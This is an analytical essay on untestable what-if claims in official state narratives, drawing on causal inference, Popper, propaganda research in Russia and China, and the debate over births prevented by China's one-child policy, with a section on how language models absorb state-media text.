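# Unfalsifiable what-if and long-run causal claims in official state narratives

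## What kind of claim is "without the ruling party there would be chaos"?

An official state narrative is the account of past, present and future that a government promotes through its leaders, media, schools and laws. Much of it is ordinary fact, which anyone with the records can check. It usually also includes counterfactual claims and long-horizon causal claims. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened if events had gone differently, such as that the country would have collapsed without the ruling party, or that unemployment would have doubled without the stimulus package. A long-horizon causal claim is that a policy or system has effects that appear only after decades, or at no stated date. Democracies and one-party states make both kinds. These claims sound empirical, but no outcome ever confirms or refutes them. Philosophers and statisticians have long worked on this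 problem. It is now a practical problem too, because people ask language models about such claims, and the models learned from text that governments partly wrote.

On 26 June 2021, days before the Chinese Communist Party's centenary, Hu Xijin, then editor-in-chief of the party-run newspaper Global Times, asked in print what China would be like today if the party did not rule it. Hu's essay, *History will give the CPC's performance the highest level of rating* (2021), makes a good specimen because Hu tries to answer the question in some detail. (CPC is the party's own abbreviation.)

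Readers can look up some of Hu's claims, such as Taiwan's population of 23 million and the combined population of South Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan, which is under 90 million. Hu also writes that the countries of Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Korean Peninsula were at roughly China's level of development in the middle of the twentieth century. This is harder to establish, but economic historians can investigate it.

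Other sentences describe a China that never existed. Hu says Chiang Kai-shek's dictatorship would have continued after the war against Japan. The country might have democratised late in the century or, which Hu considers less likely, settled long ago into two-party rotation like India's and Pakistan's. Hu thinks the most likely result is a blend of the four rich "tiger" economies, Southeast Asia and "half of India", very probably with a smaller territory and perhaps with US troops stationed on it. Hu mentions chaos only as the worse case, something China "might likely have gone through". Hu's central scenario is therefore a middling Asian country, a much more modest claim than the slogan it supports.

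The claim that without the ruling party there would be chaos is a long-run prediction that doesn't specify when it should be judged or by whom. The party also has some influence over whoever judges it. In an essay in *The Life of the Party* (Chiu, Kardon and Kelly, 2025), Daniel Koss argues that China's ruling party purges offending histories and historians and rewrites its past to justify its rule. If Chinese textbooks endorse the claim fifty years from now, that will therefore be little evidence that it was true.

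A "highest rating" is also a value judgment, as is Hu's remark that the Kuomintang, Chiang's party, did a "terrible job" on the mainland. Two readers could agree on every fact and every what-if in the essay and still rate the CPC differently, because they weigh order against liberty differently. Many sentences combine more than one kind of claim. When Hu writes that the country, "led by the CPC", achieved a leap, the leap is a matter of record, but crediting the party for it means making a claim about what would have happened without its leadership.

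Party leaders and state bodies make a stronger claim. Xi Jinping said in 2015 that without the party's leadership the country "could not have achieved today's accomplishments", a passage that the Jamestown Foundation (2021) quotes from the party-history campaign of that June. Xi's claim is true only if every alternative would have fallen short, whereas Hu's requires only that the most likely one be worse. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China and the World in the New Era* (2019) states that without firm, unified leadership China "would have tended towards division and disintegration". Reuters' *China needs strong leadership or will crumble, policy paper says* (2019) reported the same passage as a forecast that China "will move toward division and crumble". Chinese verbs do not mark tense, so a translator has to choose one, and the choice changes the kind of claim. The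 forecast would be tested if the party ever lost power, but the claim about the past seventy years will never be tested.

### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians have an exact way to state what is missing. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, building on work by Donald Rubin, gives each unit (a patient, a pupil, a country) two potential outcomes. Write Y<sub>t</sub>(u) for what would happen to unit u under a treatment t, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) for what would happen to the same unit under the alternative c. The effect of t is the difference:

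effect = Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u)

Suppose u received t. Then Y<sub>t</sub>(u) is the factual outcome, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) is the missing outcome, the one that would have occurred under c. A textbook section titled *Problem of causal inference* gives an example. A patient named Joyce gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. With a new surgery, Joyce would have died after one year. The standard treatment's effect, compared with the surgery, is 4 − 1 = 3 years of life. But Joyce's doctors can't calculate this effect because they observe only the outcome of the standard treatment.

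The same arithmetic applies to governments. According to the State Council Information Office, life expectancy in China rose from 35 in 1949 to 77 in 2018, when the world average was 72. The 77 is the factual outcome. If life expectancy in a China without the party would have stayed at 35, party rule added 42 years. If it would have reached the world average, party rule added 5 years. If it would have reached 80, party rule reduced it by 3 years. The observed number is the same in all three cases, so the disagreement is entirely about the number that nobody observed. People estimate that number using a comparator, meaning a country, period or model that stands in for the missing outcome. Comparing 77 with 35 uses China's own past as the comparator. Hu uses the rest of developing Asia, though it is open to dispute whether those are the right countries.

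Holland calls the impossibility of observing both outcomes on one unit the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference", but he doesn't think it rules out all causal inference. When you flick a light switch, you feel sure you know what the room would have looked like otherwise, because you assume the room hasn't changed in any other way that matters. Holland calls relying on this kind of assumption the scientific solution. The statistical solution exposes some units to the treatment and others to the control, and estimates the average effect over the group instead of the effect on a single unit. Both solutions rest on assumptions that are usually untestable, though often very reasonable.

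Neither solution works well for a country's political system. Nobody can rerun China's history from 1949, and nobody assigns ruling parties to countries at random. Holland's framework also defines an effect only relative to a stated alternative, and "without the party" does not name one. Hu lists three (continued dictatorship, late democratisation, early two-party rule), each with its own unobserved outcome. Until the speaker says which is meant, the party's effect is undefined, even in principle.

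### Four meanings of "unfalsifiable"

The usual complaint about such claims is that they are unfalsifiable, a term that comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. His criterion, explained in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1957), is that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it. He also held that a confirmation supports a theory only when the prediction was risky, meaning that people who did not hold the theory would not have expected the result. Popper allowed for degrees of testability, and did not think that an untestable theory had to be false or worthless.

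In political argument the word covers four different situations.

Some claims are compatible with anything we could observe. Popper's example was psychoanalysis, which could explain a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one equally well. Perhaps the closest official example is Xi's statement, quoted by the Centre for Independent Studies (2021), that history moves by its own laws and "no force can hold back its rolling wheels". Both growth and a slump fit this claim, since a slump can always be called a delay. *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* (Hope, 2025) describes a similar claim in the 2025 white paper on national security, which presents "unstoppable" historical trends as aligned with China's national rejuvenation.

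Some claims are untested but can be tested by gathering evidence or looking it up. Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight was untested until Arthur Eddington's eclipse expedition of 1919, and Hu's statement about mid-century development levels remains untested for any reader who has not looked at the statistics.

Some claims resolve too late to be of use to the people arguing about them. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts about national borders and about which states would have nuclear weapons. Philip Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project posed the questions in 1988 and 1997, and they became fully resolvable only in 2022. Unlike those questions, "History will give the highest rating" has no end date, and a prediction whose deadline can always be extended moves closer to one that no outcome could contradict.

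Finally, people reword a claim after each result. In Popper's view, the early predictions of Marx's theory of history were testable and failed, and Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) uses the term "immunizing strategies" for manoeuvres that protect a doctrine from counterevidence. Here the fault lies with the people defending the claim, and the original wording may have been testable. Popper's safeguard, quoted in the encyclopedia's entry *Karl Popper*, was to agree beforehand on which observations would refute the claim.

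In 2011, the Taipei Times reported that the state news agency Xinhua had warned that multi-party democracy could bring back the chaos of the Cultural Revolution, and had held that turmoil in some other countries "proved" it. The Cultural Revolution took place under party rule. The turmoil would have been evidence for the warning if Xinhua had said in advance that calm in other multi-party countries would count against it, but without that commitment it is only an example that fits.

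Evidence can bear on the claim that "without the ruling party there would be chaos", even though its missing outcome can never be observed. Joyce's doctors never see Joyce's death after surgery, but they can learn a lot about how similar patients fare. Similarly, the fate of other large states that lost a ruling party, or the record of the Kuomintang on Taiwan, bears on what China might have been like. "Unfalsifiable" is too blunt a word for the claim because it leaves out how far such evidence narrows the answer.

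### What corrects a language model

A predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to things and that its observations then correct. Language models are predictors of text. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model works through an enormous quantity of writing and at each point assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Then it sees the word that did come. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the standard penalty, which for a whole text is the sum over its words of

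−log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word x<sub>i</sub> after reading everything before it. The training procedure adjusts the model to make this penalty smaller.

When a text reads "Without the party, China would have fallen into chaos," a model that gave "chaos" a probability of 60% gets a penalty of about 0.5 on that word (using natural logarithms), while one that gave it 5% gets a penalty of about 3.0. So the model learns to expect "chaos" after such an opening, at least in texts of that sort. The penalty would be the same if China without the party would in truth have been peaceful, because it depends on what the author wrote. Feedback here means an observation that makes a predictor's score better or worse according to whether a claim is true. The model gets plenty of feedback on what people say about the what-if,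 but none directly on what would have happened. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes the general point that statements in pretraining text come with no "true/false" labels.

A model learns about both real and hypothetical countries only through text, but a fact about a real country leaves traces in many independent places. A model with a badly wrong idea of Taiwan's population will mispredict census tables, election results and school budgets, and each error will increase its training loss. There are no such records for a China that never existed. The model has only commentary and whatever general knowledge about states, parties and civil wars it can pick up from cases that did occur. Much depends on whether skill at the checkable cases transfers to the uncheckable one, which is an open question.

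Later training does not supply the missing observation. The paper behind OpenAI's post, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, divides modern training into pretraining and post-training. In post-training, developers typically reward answers that human or automated graders prefer, or that pass a check, such as code that runs. Graders can't observe the missing outcome either. Developers can also reward a model for giving the official answer regardless of what its other knowledge implies. After this loyalty training, the model's answer shows only what the developer wanted.

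### Constrained or unconstrained?

Loyalty training aside, a claim is constrained if the evidence would lead several highly capable predictors to the same answer even though they started from different text. That answer may be a probability, such as a one in five chance of prolonged civil war. A claim is unconstrained if equally accurate predictors can go on disagreeing about it because nothing they observe would show which answer is right. It is possible to prove that data on what happened can leave some what-ifs open in this way. The central question about official what-ifs is which ones are constrained. A single essay can contain both kinds. For example, "China's territory would be smaller" might turn out to be constrained while "China would have no satellite navigation system" is not.

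The answer matters because the share of state media in training text varies widely by language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from large collections of web text that developers use for training. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian, but only 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. A high share need not mean propaganda, since the count includes editorially independent public broadcasters, which account for the 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk. In English, state media make up well under 1% of pages, but the proportion of those pages that came from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The steep rise at the end of that period came mostly from independent outlets blocking web crawlers.

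The low Chinese figure is misleading because Li and colleagues counted pages by web address, which misses state wording copied onto other sites. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for copied wording and found that 1.64% of the documents in a Chinese training collection overlapped heavily with news that the state had scripted or curated. Only 12% of those matches were on known government or news sites, so most of the state's wording reached the training text through other sites. That 12% is about 0.2% of the collection, so the two counts agree better than they first appear to. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share with such overlap ran from about 3% to 24%.

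Waight and colleagues also found that extra training on state-scripted news made a small open model answer more favourably about China's government. A far more capable model trained on the same text should discount it when evidence constrains the claim. On such claims, models from Beijing and California would converge on one answer as they improved, whether or not it was the official one. Greater capability doesn't produce this convergence on unconstrained claims. A model could predict elections, harvests and wars as well as any rival and still reproduce a state's account of the disasters it had prevented.

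Developers are already choosing among national accounts of the world. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual language model, reports filtering Russian-language web text by topic on the ground that Russian law suppresses alternatives to the official view and leaves the remaining text one-sided. Such filtering should make little difference to a sufficiently capable model's answer about a constrained claim. If the claim is unconstrained, the filtering helps determine the answer, and testing the model's accuracy on events that happened would not reveal this effect.

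## Why do governments rely on claims that citizens cannot check?

A government that wants credit for the state of the country has to make a counterfactual claim, and undemocratic governments now want such credit too. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2018) describe modern autocrats as having replaced official ideology and the rhetoric of fear with a rhetoric of performance. Citizens can see some of that performance in prices and jobs, but not how much of it the government caused. If governments shape their stories deliberately, they should do so mostly in claims about causes, and there is good evidence that this happens in Russia.

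### Blame and credit on Russian television

*How Autocrats Manipulate Economic News* (Rozenas and Stukal, 2019) examines more than 300,000 news reports from 17 years of broadcasts by Channel One, a state-controlled Russian network. Arturas Rozenas said on the statistics podcast Stats and Stories that they had expected to find censorship, but their statistical model showed practically no sign that the channel suppressed bad economic news. When they read the bad news, they noticed that a fall in the stock market or the oil price usually came with an explanation, most often global economic forces or the actions of foreign governments, especially the United States. Across the full set of reports, the channel credited Putin with 25% of the good economic news, while the share of bad news it attributed to him was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other Russian officials got some blame,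 but they got credit more often.

Rozenas thinks the channel reports bad economic news because viewers already know it from grocery prices and from neighbours who can't find work. However, Russian state media leave out protests and official corruption, and someone living far from St Petersburg may never learn that people marched there. In *The Popularity Costs of Economic Crisis* (2018), Rosenfeld used data on more than 67,000 Russian respondents and found that people do judge the economy from personal experience and local conditions, and rely on these more heavily when they think the media are biased.

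Failing to detect censorship over 17 years doesn't mean there was none. The Moscow Times, in *Putin Stance on Ruble Crisis Echoed by Russian State Media* (2014), reported that when the rouble hit a new low of 40 to the dollar on 6 October, neither main state channel mentioned it in its main evening bulletin. During the 2008 crisis, the same newspaper, in *Economic Crisis Will Not Be Televised*, described channels ignoring or playing down Russia's troubles while covering America's at length. In 2014, Dmitry Kiselyov, a prominent state television presenter, followed the usual pattern by blaming the rouble's weakness on global economic shifts, the war in Ukraine and sanctions, but not on government policy.

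"Sanctions caused the fall" is a counterfactual claim. Any viewer can check the exchange rate, but nobody can look up what it would have been in 2014 without sanctions. Kiselyov's explanation may well have been partly right, since outside shocks do hurt currencies. The better evidence of manipulation is the asymmetry in blame and credit over many years. Outside forces also help economies, as oil prices helped Russia's in the 2000s, so a broadcaster that simply reported causes would sometimes blame Putin for the bad years and credit high oil prices for the good ones.

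### Four events on Weibo

Luo and Wang (2025), in *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes*, compared four events that differed in how well citizens could check the official version. They drew a random sample of 300,000 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and collected posts from January to early May 2022. They kept only verified accounts belonging to government bodies, media outlets and celebrities, whom the state often recruits to spread its messages, which left 2,959,577 posts. They then used software to reduce the sentences to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "Jiangsu sets up investigation team", and found the most common triplets for each event.

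The researchers used their own judgment to rank the events by how easily citizens could check official claims about them. Shanghai residents living through the city's lockdown could compare official statements with what they had to eat. When influencers posted videos of a woman kept in chains in Fengxian, a poor county in eastern China, citizens and journalists travelled there to investigate. The Beijing Winter Olympics were harder to check because the organisers had cancelled public ticket sales. The war in Ukraine was the hardest, because of distance, language and the blocking of foreign news.

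Luo and Wang found that the message depended on whether an event was good or bad for the government's image. Posts about the Olympics promoted national pride, while posts about the Shanghai lockdown and the chained woman described officials responding to problems. They also found that the state strayed further from the facts when people could not check its claims. On Shanghai, government and media accounts wrote most often about people and supplies arriving to help (1,595 times), but they also plainly reported new cases and deaths (522 times). On Ukraine, official and celebrity accounts made the causal claim that NATO provoked Russia, and some of them repeated unproven allegations about American biological experiments.

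The evidence for this last finding is weaker than the Russian evidence because it covers only four events, and the hardest one to check is also the only foreign war. The software also loses a lot of meaning. It recorded "Ukraine joined NATO" 206 times in government and media posts, but the sample sentences are questions about whether Ukraine would join or warnings against it. Luo and Wang treat "the US implements genocide" as part of the war story, though their sample posts share a Foreign Ministry document about Native Americans.

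The Fengxian case also shows that governments can make claims harder to check. The authorities allowed only state media to interview people and report there, and censors removed posts. Luo and Wang found only 3,316 posts about the case, compared with at least 149,526 about each of the other events. But millions of people had already seen the first videos, so the state still had to give some account of what happened.

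### Choosing the story after the facts are in

A story about causes can persuade people who know all the facts. Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam model this in "Using Models to Persuade" (2021). Their speaker can't hide or change the data, and can only propose a way of interpreting it, after seeing it. Listeners compare the proposal with the interpretation they would otherwise have used, adopt whichever makes the data more probable, and then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The fit of an interpretation m is the probability that it gives to the data, averaged over the possible states of the world s:

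fit(m) = Σ<sub>s</sub> Pr(s) × Pr(data | s, m)

Suppose a citizen thinks the government is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Over the past four years, the economy grew for two years and then slumped for two. The citizen assumes the economy grows in 80% of years under a competent government and in 40% of years under an incompetent one. The record has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0256 if the government is competent and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0576 if it isn't. The fit is the average of these, about 0.042, and the citizen's belief that the government is competent drops from 50% to 31%.

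Now state television points out that foreign sanctions began in year three. It claims that under a competent government the economy always grows unless there are sanctions, in which case it always slumps. On this story, the record has a probability of 1 if the government is competent and still 0.0576 if it isn't. The fit rises to 0.53, so the citizen adopts the sanctions story and now thinks there is a 95% chance that the government is competent.

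The opposition can use the same method. It points out that oil was expensive in years one and two, and says that an incompetent government gets growth when oil is expensive and a slump when it is cheap. Under this story, the record has a probability of 1 if the government is incompetent and still 0.0256 if it is competent. The fit is 0.51, and a citizen who adopts the story thinks the government is less than 3% likely to be competent. The two stories fit the record almost equally well but lead to opposite conclusions. To choose between them, a citizen would need to know how the economy would have done without the sanctions, or with cheap oil in the first two years, and the record doesn't contain either.

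Both speakers explained events after they knew the outcome. If the slumps had come in years one and three, state television could have looked for foreign shocks in those years instead. That is why Popper wanted people to agree beforehand on what would refute a claim.

There is a limit to what a speaker can achieve this way. By Bayes' rule, a listener's final belief in a state s is Pr(s) × Pr(data | s, m) / fit(m). Since no probability exceeds 1, it follows that

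fit(m) ≤ Pr(s) / final belief in s

Suppose a sceptic starts only 5% confident that the government is competent, and the sceptic's own interpretation has a fit of 0.056. A story that raised this confidence to 95% could have a fit of at most 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053, so the sceptic would reject it. The limit is loose, however, because the sceptic could accept a story that raised it to 89%. It loosens further as the record lengthens, because each extra year of ups and downs makes the whole sequence less probable under the sceptic's own interpretation. Seventy years of national history therefore leave far more room for a tailored story than four years of growth figures.

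The listeners in this model don't consider the speaker's motives, or how many other stories the speaker could have told if the data had been different.

In "A Model of Competing Narratives" (2020), Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler instead assume that people favour the combination of narrative and policy that promises the best future. They represent a narrative as a causal diagram, with arrows between selected variables. People work out what the diagram implies from real long-run correlations, so a narrative can mislead without any false statistics. Even the warning that "without the party there would be chaos" fits this model, because it also implies the hopeful message that keeping the party will keep the country safe.

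### Do such stories work?

Blaming outsiders may achieve less than the first model suggests. Aytaç (2021), in *Effectiveness of Incumbent's Strategic Communication during Economic Crisis under Electoral Authoritarianism*, ran an experiment with 2,027 people in Turkey in the summer of 2019, after a currency crisis had pushed up prices. All participants read a reminder about the cost of living, and most then read a statement based on real remarks by President Erdoğan or his allies. Blaming foreign powers lowered the responsibility people assigned to the government by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it didn't raise approval of its economic policy. Blaming the world economy or the central bank had no clear effect on either. The statements that raised approval were those that put security threats ahead of the economy. Respondents paid the higher prices every week, but few could assess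 a security threat themselves. Opposition supporters did not respond to any of the statements.

Fear of disorder has a clearer effect, though mostly on how people see Western democracy. Rex Weiye Deng tested this in *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?*, an experiment with 1,050 people in China in November 2022. One group read a state-media Weibo post about 86 shootings in one day in the United States, and another read one about the police killing a Trump supporter during the 2021 attack on the Capitol. The control group read a post about autumn. The shootings post lowered people's rating of how well democracy works in the West by 6.8 percentage points, and the Capitol post lowered it by 5.6. Support for democratic reform in China fell by 5.0 points after the shootings post, which was significant only at the 10% level, and by 3.5 points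 after the Capitol post, which was not significant.

Support for China's own system barely changed. Deng measured it in three ways for each post, and only one of the six results was statistically significant even at the 10% level. Support may have had little room to rise, since 78.7% of the control group already said that the system worked well or very well. People may also give safe answers to such questions. But a word-association test, which makes this harder to do, found only 50.2% of the control group positive, and the posts did little to raise that figure either. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (Mattingly and Yao, 2022) similarly found that nationalist propaganda made Chinese respondents angrier and more anti-foreign, in some cases for up to a week, but did not improve their view of the government's performance.

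A counterfactual claim can win a government credit just by making the alternative look worse. Someone whose opinion of life in China stays the same will give the party more credit if they come to think much worse of life under democracy. Respondents knew that the events in Deng's posts were real, but they could not check the suggestion that democracy causes such disorder and would cause it in China.

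In Russia, state media could draw on disorder that viewers had lived through. GDP per person in 1998 was 61% of its 1991 level, and in 2003 state-controlled media began a campaign recalling the misery of the 1990s. Belmonte and Rochlitz (2019), in *The political economy of collective memories*, combined data on national television and radio with the text of 3,832 regional and local newspapers. They found that after the campaign began, the government did better and the liberal opposition worse in regions that had suffered more in the 1990s. The effect of the newspaper campaign was stronger where there was less political competition and where the governor belonged to the ruling party. But the study was observational, and regions that collapsed furthest in the 1990s may also have recovered most in the 2000s. Grateful voters there could have moved towards the government without any reminders.

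Riddle's *(Mis)remembering 1990s Russia* describes how the opposition also invoked the 1990s, but as a decade of freedom. A government's story about past chaos can fail when people remember the period differently. A companion paper by Belmonte and Rochlitz, *Collective memories, propaganda and authoritarian political support* (2020), discusses Chile's 1988 vote on whether Augusto Pinochet should rule for another eight years. Pinochet's campaign reminded voters of the political and economic chaos before the 1973 coup, but many Chileans remembered those years chiefly for their freedom, and he lost. Chilean voters over about thirty could compare the official account with their own memories, whereas hardly anyone in mainland China today has adult memories of life before the Communist Party took power.

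### Do leaders believe their own stories?

Governments may be less calculating than this suggests, because leaders can't observe what would have happened otherwise any more than citizens can. If a leader wrongly believes that the country would collapse without the party, no event will correct the mistake. Sincere beliefs of this kind would therefore be most common where deliberate manipulation would be easiest. People in general also tend to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure.

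Leaders' private remarks give some support to this explanation. Stephen Kotkin, a biographer of Stalin, has often remarked that Soviet leaders spoke in private much as they did in public. In a speech to officials in late 2012 that later leaked, Xi Jinping blamed the Soviet collapse on a party that had lost its convictions. But a leader may also say such things to officials to frighten them into staying loyal.

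There is also evidence that rulers did not invent the fears they used. EconPol's *Russia's "Impressionable Years" and Putin's Inheritance* uses survey data to show that Russians gave less priority to democratic freedoms in 1995 than in 1990, years before Putin came to power. Putin lived through the same collapse and may have drawn the same lesson. Pinochet called the 1988 vote believing that the government would win, which suggests that its leaders overestimated how many people shared their view of the past. The treatment of reporters in Fengxian looks much more calculated, but the authorities there were protecting an account of the facts rather than a what-if claim. Most governments are probably both sincere and calculating, and neither makes a counterfactual claim more likely to be true.

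### Elected governments and the disasters that did not happen

Elected leaders have a related problem. Voters seldom reward them for preventing harm, because voters see relief payments but not the damage that was prevented. In "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra used American data on disaster spending and presidential elections to show that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of future damage.

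To get credit for preventing a flood, a government has to persuade voters that the flood would otherwise have come. A government that has prevented nothing can say the same thing, and voters who were not flooded cannot tell which claim is true. Predictions that the other side would bring disaster are hard to check for the same reason. A contributor to FREE Policy Briefs, a series on Eastern European economies, summed up Armenia's 2026 election in the word "Threat", because each party's main message was that choosing anyone else could endanger the country's existence.

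Rozenas pointed out that voters in a democracy can easily compare what different news outlets report. This helps them catch false factual claims and hear rival explanations. But even if the citizen in the four-year example listened to both state television and the opposition, they still could not tell from the record whether sanctions or oil had made the difference.

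## How many births did China's one-child policy prevent?

Chinese officials have long said that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Like other claims about averted harm, this one depends on an outcome nobody observed, in this case the number of births without the policy. But officials gave a figure, outsiders found out how they calculated it, and demographers have since made many estimates of their own. These range from no effect to more than 900 million people, depending on what the demographers count and which countries they compare China with.

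Demographers use two measures here. The crude birth rate is the number of births in a year per 1,000 people. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if that year's birth rates held throughout her life. About 2.1 children per woman keeps a population stable in the long run.

China limited births before the one-child policy. In the early 1970s the government launched the "later, longer, fewer" campaign, which set minimum ages for marriage, required gaps of about four years between births, and allowed two children in cities and three in the countryside. The one-child limit followed in 1979–80. From the mid-1980s most rural couples could have a second child if their first was a girl. The government dropped the one-child limit at the start of 2016.

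### A straight line from 1950

Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, traced the official figure to an internal study that China's family planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. The method needs little more than a ruler. China's official crude birth rate was 37.0 in 1950 and 33.4 in 1970, a fall of 0.18 a year. The study assumed that without birth control the rate would have gone on falling at about that pace. Another 28 years of it gives

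33.4 − 28 × 0.18 ≈ 28.4 births per 1,000 people in 1998

The actual rate that year was 15.6, according to *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*, a news report in Science (Hvistendahl 2017). In a population of about 1.2 billion, the gap of 12.8 comes to more than 15 million births in 1998. The gaps for every year since 1970 add up to the study's figure of 338 million prevented births.

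China's birth rate fluctuated even before 1970. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) point out in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* that it was 34.0 per 1,000 people in 1957, fell to 18.2 in 1961 during the famine, and rose to 43.4 in 1963.

They also describe how the estimate rose from 338 million to 400 million. By the early 2000s the commission faced census data showing fertility well below replacement and proposals from leading Chinese demographers to phase out the one-child limit. In May 2006 its minister, Zhang Weiqing, wrote in the party journal Qiushi that birth control since 1970 had prevented 400 million births by the end of 2005. He added that this left out births that economic development would have prevented anyway. But the straight-line method includes them, since it attributes every departure from the old trend to birth control. Three years later a vice minister repeated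 the figure at the Copenhagen climate conference. The starting date had moved from 1970 to 1980, which attributed all the prevented births to the one-child policy, but the total was still 400 million.

### The critics' objections

Moving the date matters because most of the fall in fertility came before 1980. China's total fertility rate dropped from almost six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. Whyte and colleagues calculate that at least 70% of the decline since 1970 happened in the 1970s. Fertility then fluctuated for most of the 1980s, even though doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations in 1983 alone. It fell below replacement only around 1990.

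Whyte and colleagues also compared China with the 16 countries of more than a million people that had similar birth rates in 1970 and complete data, among them Brazil, Thailand, South Korea and Venezuela. None had mandatory birth limits. Their average crude birth rate fell from 35.6 per 1,000 people in 1970 to 22.0 in 1998, far below the 28.4 the official study projected for China. China's economy also grew faster than any of theirs, and birth rates usually fall as incomes, schooling and cities grow. So Whyte and colleagues expect that without mandatory limits, China's birth rate would have fallen faster than the average of the 16.

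Whyte and colleagues call the 400 million figure "entirely bogus". But lowering the hypothetical birth rate from 28.4 to 22.0 only halves its gap with China's actual rate in 1998, from 12.8 to 6.4. They also accept that coercion played the main part in the decline of the 1970s, when local officials were already tracking women's pregnancies and pressing them to have abortions. They object to the size of the number and to crediting the one-child policy for it.

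### Giving China another country's fertility

*The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind 2017) used the critics' 16 countries to produce an estimate, which the critics had not done themselves. Goodkind, a demographer at the US Census Bureau who published as an independent researcher, projected China's 1970 population of 814 million forward by age and sex, once with China's own fertility and once with a comparator's, keeping death rates the same. The difference between the two populations is the estimated number of people missing because of birth limits.

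By 2015 the difference was about 360 million with Vietnam as the comparison, 520 million with the critics' 16 countries, and 940 million with India. Goodkind treats the Indian figure as an upper limit because Indians had much less schooling. In 2001, 58% of adults in India could read, compared with 86% in China.

These totals keep growing because a girl who wasn't born in 1975 couldn't have children in 2000. In the 16-country projection, by 2012 more than half of each year's missing births were missing because the mothers were never born. Goodkind expects the missing population to reach almost 950 million by 2060.

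Zhang's claim ran only to 2005. For that year, Goodkind's projections give 257 million fewer people when China is compared with Vietnam and 381 million fewer when it is compared with the 16 countries. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that the government exaggerated, and by the Vietnam comparison it certainly did. But 381 million fewer people implies close to 400 million fewer births, since some of those born would have died by 2005. The official study may therefore have reached a reasonable total for all birth control, although its method was indefensible.

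Goodkind makes a bolder claim about the one-child policy itself. The 16-country projection for 1980 has 73 million more children than China had. He projected that larger population forward using China's actual fertility after 1980, and by 2015 it exceeded China's real population by 122 million. He attributes that difference to the campaign of the 1970s and the remaining 400 million or so to the one-child era.

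### The jump in 1980

That subtraction assumes that the one-child policy caused the whole gap between China's fertility after 1980 and the average of the 16 countries, which was 4.6 children per woman in 1980. China's rate was 2.8 in 1979. When Wang and colleagues repeated the projection, they could reproduce Goodkind's result only by assuming that fertility would have jumped from 2.8 to 4.6 in a single year without the one-child policy. Goodkind told Hvistendahl that he had assumed a jump to 4.0. By comparison, American fertility rose by less than half a child per woman between 1945 and 1946, at the start of the baby boom.

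Wang and colleagues then tried smaller jumps and kept the rest of Goodkind's set-up. With the 16 countries, the one-child policy's estimated effect by 2015 is 305 million people for a jump to 4.0, 239 million for a jump to 3.5 and 173 million for a jump to 3.0. With Vietnam, the estimates for the same jumps are 233, 181 and 130 million. Wang and colleagues don't endorse any of these numbers, and think no simple projection can produce an accurate one.

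Goodkind answered his critics in *If Science Had Come First* (2018) and repeated his reasons for expecting fertility to rebound in *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"* (2019). He argued that many women whom the 1970s campaign had stopped from having children in their twenties would have wanted them in their thirties. China was also breaking up its collective farms, where officials could easily monitor pregnancies, and parents who lost the collective's support would need children to look after them in old age. Finally, the government relaxed its rules on late marriage in 1980, and young couples rushed to marry. Goodkind chose 4.0 births per woman because Taiwan's fertility was at that level ten years after it had matched China's 1970 level.

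Some of this, especially the break-up of the farms, would have happened even without a one-child policy. The argument about marriage is weaker. As Wang and colleagues note, officials relaxed the marriage rules because they thought the one-child limit had made them unnecessary. Without the limit, officials would probably have kept those rules. Fertility rose in 1981 and 1982 even with the limit in force, which suggests that the upward pressure on fertility was real. A rebound to between 3.0 and 3.5 is therefore believable, but there is little evidence for an immediate jump to 4.6.

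### Vietnam, Thailand or Taiwan?

Goodkind considers Vietnam the best single country to compare with China. Both countries have a Confucian heritage, went through a communist revolution, and introduced market reforms under one-party rule. When China's income per head first passed $3,000, its fertility rate was 1.5. At the same income, Vietnam's was 1.9, and the other Asian countries he examined had rates of 2.1 or more. He concludes that China reached very low fertility two or three decades too early for development to explain it.

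Wang and colleagues reply that China and Vietnam have diverged economically. The two countries were about equally urban in 1980, but by 2015 city dwellers made up 56% of China's population and 34% of Vietnam's, and China's income per head was more than three times as high. Wang and colleagues consider Thailand a closer match because its fertility has followed almost the same path as China's since the mid-1980s without coercive limits. However, Thailand was richer than China for most of that time, so by Goodkind's reasoning Thailand's fertility should have been lower than China's.

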